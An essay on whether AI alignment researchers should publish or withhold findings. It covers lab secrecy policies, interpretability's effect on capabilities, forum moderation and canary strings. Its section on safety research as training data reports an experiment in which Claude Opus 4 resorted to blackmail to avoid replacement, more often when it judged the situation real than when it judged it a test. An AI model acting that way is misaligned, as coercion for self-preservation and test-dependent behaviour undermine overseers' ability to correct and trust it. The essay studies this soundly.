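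Leahy, the coordinator, knows about every secret and private project. Anyone can ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. To let another person into a secret, a member first asks the project leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. If someone objects, the coordinator decides. He can also veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepts, but should do so only if he has private information about that person.

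It is easier to make a project's label stricter than to relax it. Someone who wants to reclassify a private or public project as secret has to convince the coordinator and usually the project leader. Under the policy, they should do this carefully, because hiding something can draw attention to it.

Conjecture keeps its lists short because a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The rules also cover techniques that are already public. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a published method for training networks faster, since that would suggest to others that the method is worth investigating. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard.

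Conjecture's policy leans heavily towards secrecy. Any member can block a release, so the most cautious person decides for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The outside reviewers were meant to add other opinions, but Conjecture was still recruiting them when it published the policy. The coordinator also has a lot of power, because he decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, his deputy decides.

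### Anthropic's review and EleutherAI's openness

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks of any sort, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether such methods work. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but, for similar reasons, held back its release and used it for safety research until other companies' public models had come closer to matching it.

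Classifying research as alignment or capabilities work doesn't settle whether to publish it, because RLHF counts as alignment work and also made chatbots commercially useful. Anthropic staff have said that the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. The staff declined to discuss the criteria in detail, so outsiders can't check the decisions or copy the method.

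EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to rebuild OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Stella Biderman, who leads it, told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was stifling research on the model's abilities, limitations and biases. Over the next two years, the group released three models, each the largest open-source language model at the time.

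EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* says that releasing one is a net benefit to society because it enables more safety research. EleutherAI's founders also argued that everyone already knew the dangerous information, which was that large language models worked and kept improving with size. In Bostrom's terms, this knowledge was an idea hazard that OpenAI had already published, and EleutherAI was adding only data.

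*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished its largest model about two months sooner. It estimates that Meta would have finished its own GPT-3-sized model only two weeks sooner, because it had more engineers with more experience. These estimates are rough (the range for EleutherAI runs from one month to six), but the difference between the two groups is plausible, and it suggests that withholding details slows volunteers more than the companies whose progress worries people most.

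### Policies that need an employer

The policies of MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic all rely on employment. Conjecture asks staff and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including executives. MIRI and Anthropic can decide what their employees publish as part of their jobs. A forum has no contract with its users. It can delete a post or close an account, but by then others may have read the post.

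EleutherAI's approach needs no enforcement, which makes it easy for volunteers to follow. For secrets shared between organisations, Conjecture relies mostly on reputation, since the alignment field is small and people would remember a leak. Reputation could also work for forum members who use their real names or have had the same pseudonym for years, but it gives a new pseudonymous user little reason to keep a secret.

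Volunteers can still use parts of these schemes by agreement. For example, three people working on a project can list who knows about it and promise to consult one another before telling anyone else.

### Has interpretability research sped up AI?

Much of the argument about publication has concerned interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. One of the field's best-known discoveries is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever word came next then will come next again. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, the component helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Ms". Anthropic thinks this mechanism accounts for a significant share of language models' ability to learn from the text they are given.

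In late 2022, researchers at Stanford used recall tests based on induction heads to work out why some less compute-intensive alternatives to the transformer, the standard language model design, performed poorly. They then built a better alternative, called H3. The designers of Hyena, a similar system from 2023, also credited interpretability research. Alignment researchers began to ask whether they should keep such findings private.

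H3 clearly used an interpretability result, but this doesn't show that the result sped up AI much. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a researcher who had helped start the debate said that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Engineers have often tried to build clever structure into networks, but simpler designs with more computing power have usually beaten these designs. The commenter listed only a few exceptions. Still, H3 had some influence, since commercial models now combine Mamba, a later design in the same family, with a transformer.

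*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a stronger example. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first word of a text, even when it is irrelevant. Researchers who studied these "attention sinks" found ways to make models handle long texts better, and OpenAI built a related adjustment into its open-weight model gpt-oss. The essay counts this work as interpretability, but much of it aimed to make models more efficient, so the example is weak evidence that alignment researchers speed up AI by accident.

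The safety benefits of interpretability have also been modest so far. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a hidden objective into a model and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, partly with interpretability tools, though they also searched the training data and questioned the model. RLHF has had a much larger effect on both capabilities and safety. Anthropic says several of its later safety methods would have been impossible without it.

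One way to compare the two effects is to express both as time. Suppose that dangerous AI is C months away and that alignment researchers need A more months to prepare for it. Their margin is C − A. If publishing a result saves alignment researchers a months and capability researchers c months, the new margin is

(C − c) − (A − a) = (C − A) + (a − c).

Publishing a paper helps if it saves alignment researchers more time than is lost by bringing dangerous AI forward. Most papers probably don't bring it forward at all, but a few bring it forward a lot. Suppose a paper would save alignment researchers one day and has a 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 200 days. The expected loss is two days, so the paper should be withheld. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is a fifth of a day, and the paper should be published. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance for a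 new idea.

The harmless record of past papers is only weak evidence about future ones. Interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities because it isn't yet very good. If so, a method that could reliably detect deception might also help engineers build better models. The record does support publishing routine results, such as another example of a known mechanism. Citations show influence but not time saved, so researchers could ask the designers of systems like H3 how much longer their work would have taken without the interpretability result.

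### Withholding by default and the replies

Some alignment researchers think that nearly everything the field produces speeds up capabilities more than alignment. Many more people work on capabilities, and they have more money, so they will probably get more use out of any general insight. Alignment also seems to require more steps that must happen in order, which makes it harder to speed up. On this view, people should share ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues, and those without such colleagues should keep their ideas to themselves.

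One reply is that it is surprisingly hard to help AI companies by accident. They already have more ideas than they can test, and their researchers rarely change direction because of an untested suggestion on a forum. Newcomers in particular tend to overestimate how original their ideas are. If this is right, the most important information is which ideas work, and experimental results need more care than speculation. But people disagree widely about how much publication norms affect capability progress. One participant in the debate guessed that they could change its speed by about 10%, and accepted that others could reasonably think they made no difference.

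Other replies concern what the field loses when work is kept private. Kwa's team missed criticism that would have saved it months. People without connections usually get noticed by publishing, so a field that shares its work privately will have trouble finding them. Researchers may also repeat one another's failures. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed. Failed approaches to alignment seem especially worth publishing, since they could save other researchers a lot of time and would rarely help anyone build a stronger model.

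Withholding findings may also hinder independent researchers more than AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do their own work on making models safe. Their staff can use their own safety findings regardless of what outsiders publish, while independent researchers depend on what others make public.

The case for withholding by default is logically sound, but its central claim, that c is usually larger than a, is a guess. The drawbacks of secrecy are better documented, at least at MIRI.

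### What open venues do

Alignment researchers often begin by sending a draft to a few people they trust, usually as an online document. They may then post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, put a preprint online or submit it to a conference. At each step they reach more readers, and a smaller share of those readers care about alignment. Researchers don't fully control how far their work spreads, because a forum post shared on social media can reach more people than a conference paper.

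Researchers who are unsure about a finding are usually told to ask someone more senior. This is good advice for those who know someone senior, but others have no obvious person to ask. Experienced researchers do reassure beginners that a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to be dangerous.

Wasil and colleagues suggest more formal steps for AI companies: a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publication, a review board that includes safety and security staff, and private repositories that record when a researcher deposited a finding. The time stamp addresses the fear of losing credit by letting researchers prove later that they had the idea first. Volunteers could copy the questionnaire and the time stamp fairly easily, but a review board needs people who will reliably read submissions.

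Hackathon organisers can ask teams about risks before their work becomes public. Apart Research, which runs weekend AI safety hackathons, has asked teams at some of its events to add an appendix on limitations and dual-use risks to their reports. This takes little effort and makes people consider misuse at least once. However, teams write these appendices in the last hours of the weekend, and a beginner may not recognise a capability insight, so organisers who want to catch one have to read the entries before publishing them.

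Forum moderators usually act after a post has appeared, and removing it can make matters worse. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. By this reasoning, reading the post could put someone at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. He later said he had not believed the argument but objected to Roko publishing something Roko himself thought could harm readers.

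The ban made "Roko's basilisk" famous. Copies of the post survived elsewhere, and journalists soon wrote about an idea supposedly so dangerous that a forum had banned discussion of it. Without the deletion, most readers would probably have forgotten the strange argument within a week.

This effect could be stronger for a capability insight than it was for the basilisk. If companies have plenty of ideas but don't know which ones work, they can infer from a conspicuous deletion that an informed person took this one seriously. Moderators could instead ask the author privately to withdraw the post, preferably within the first few hours. It is hard to estimate how often quiet removal succeeds, because successful removals go unnoticed.

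### Safety research as training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including papers about how to catch misbehaving models. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that this material could teach future models to recognise tests and hide bad intentions. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it stated the situation was real and 6.5% when it stated it was being tested. This is good evidence that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, but it doesn't show that the model learned this from published research.

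There is more direct evidence that training text about AI affects how models behave. In a study published in January 2026, the nonprofit Geodesic Research and its collaborators trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about aligned AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless weakened both effects but did not remove them. The extra documents were synthetic and the models were small by current standards, so the study is weak evidence of how much a typical safety paper affects a leading model. The researchers also didn't test whether a model trained on text about a detection method learns to evade it.

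Some researchers add a canary string, a long random marker, to documents that they don't want models to learn from. A developer can search its training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. This fails if the developer doesn't run the search or if people copy the text without the marker. Summaries and news reports usually leave it out. Users have got both GPT-4's base version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reproduce the marker used in a well-known set of test questions, so at least some text containing it was in their training data.

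Markers therefore suit test questions and long transcripts of misbehaving models, which few people need to quote. They are much less useful for a general argument or a widely discussed method. The results for aligned AI also suggest that developers could add better examples to the training data instead of asking researchers to publish less.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, and they can test many ideas that people would not have had time to try. Companies are therefore likely to independently rediscover withheld findings sooner. If a company would have taken 20 months to find an idea that an alignment researcher is withholding, AI that makes its research five times as fast would reduce that to four months.

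Alignment researchers whose work also goes five times as fast can do as much in those four months as they could have done in the original 20, but legislators, review boards and volunteers who work at human speed have only a fifth of the time. The speed-up will be smaller for ideas that need testing on a very large model, because computing power limits how many such tests a company can run.

AI tools also make it harder to keep an idea private. A researcher who develops an idea with a company's chatbot sends it to the servers of an AI developer that might use it. Running an open-weight model locally avoids this, as it does for embargoed software flaws, but the model is usually weaker. Someone who wants to withhold an idea has to choose which kind of model to use at the start of the project, probably before knowing whether the idea is any good.
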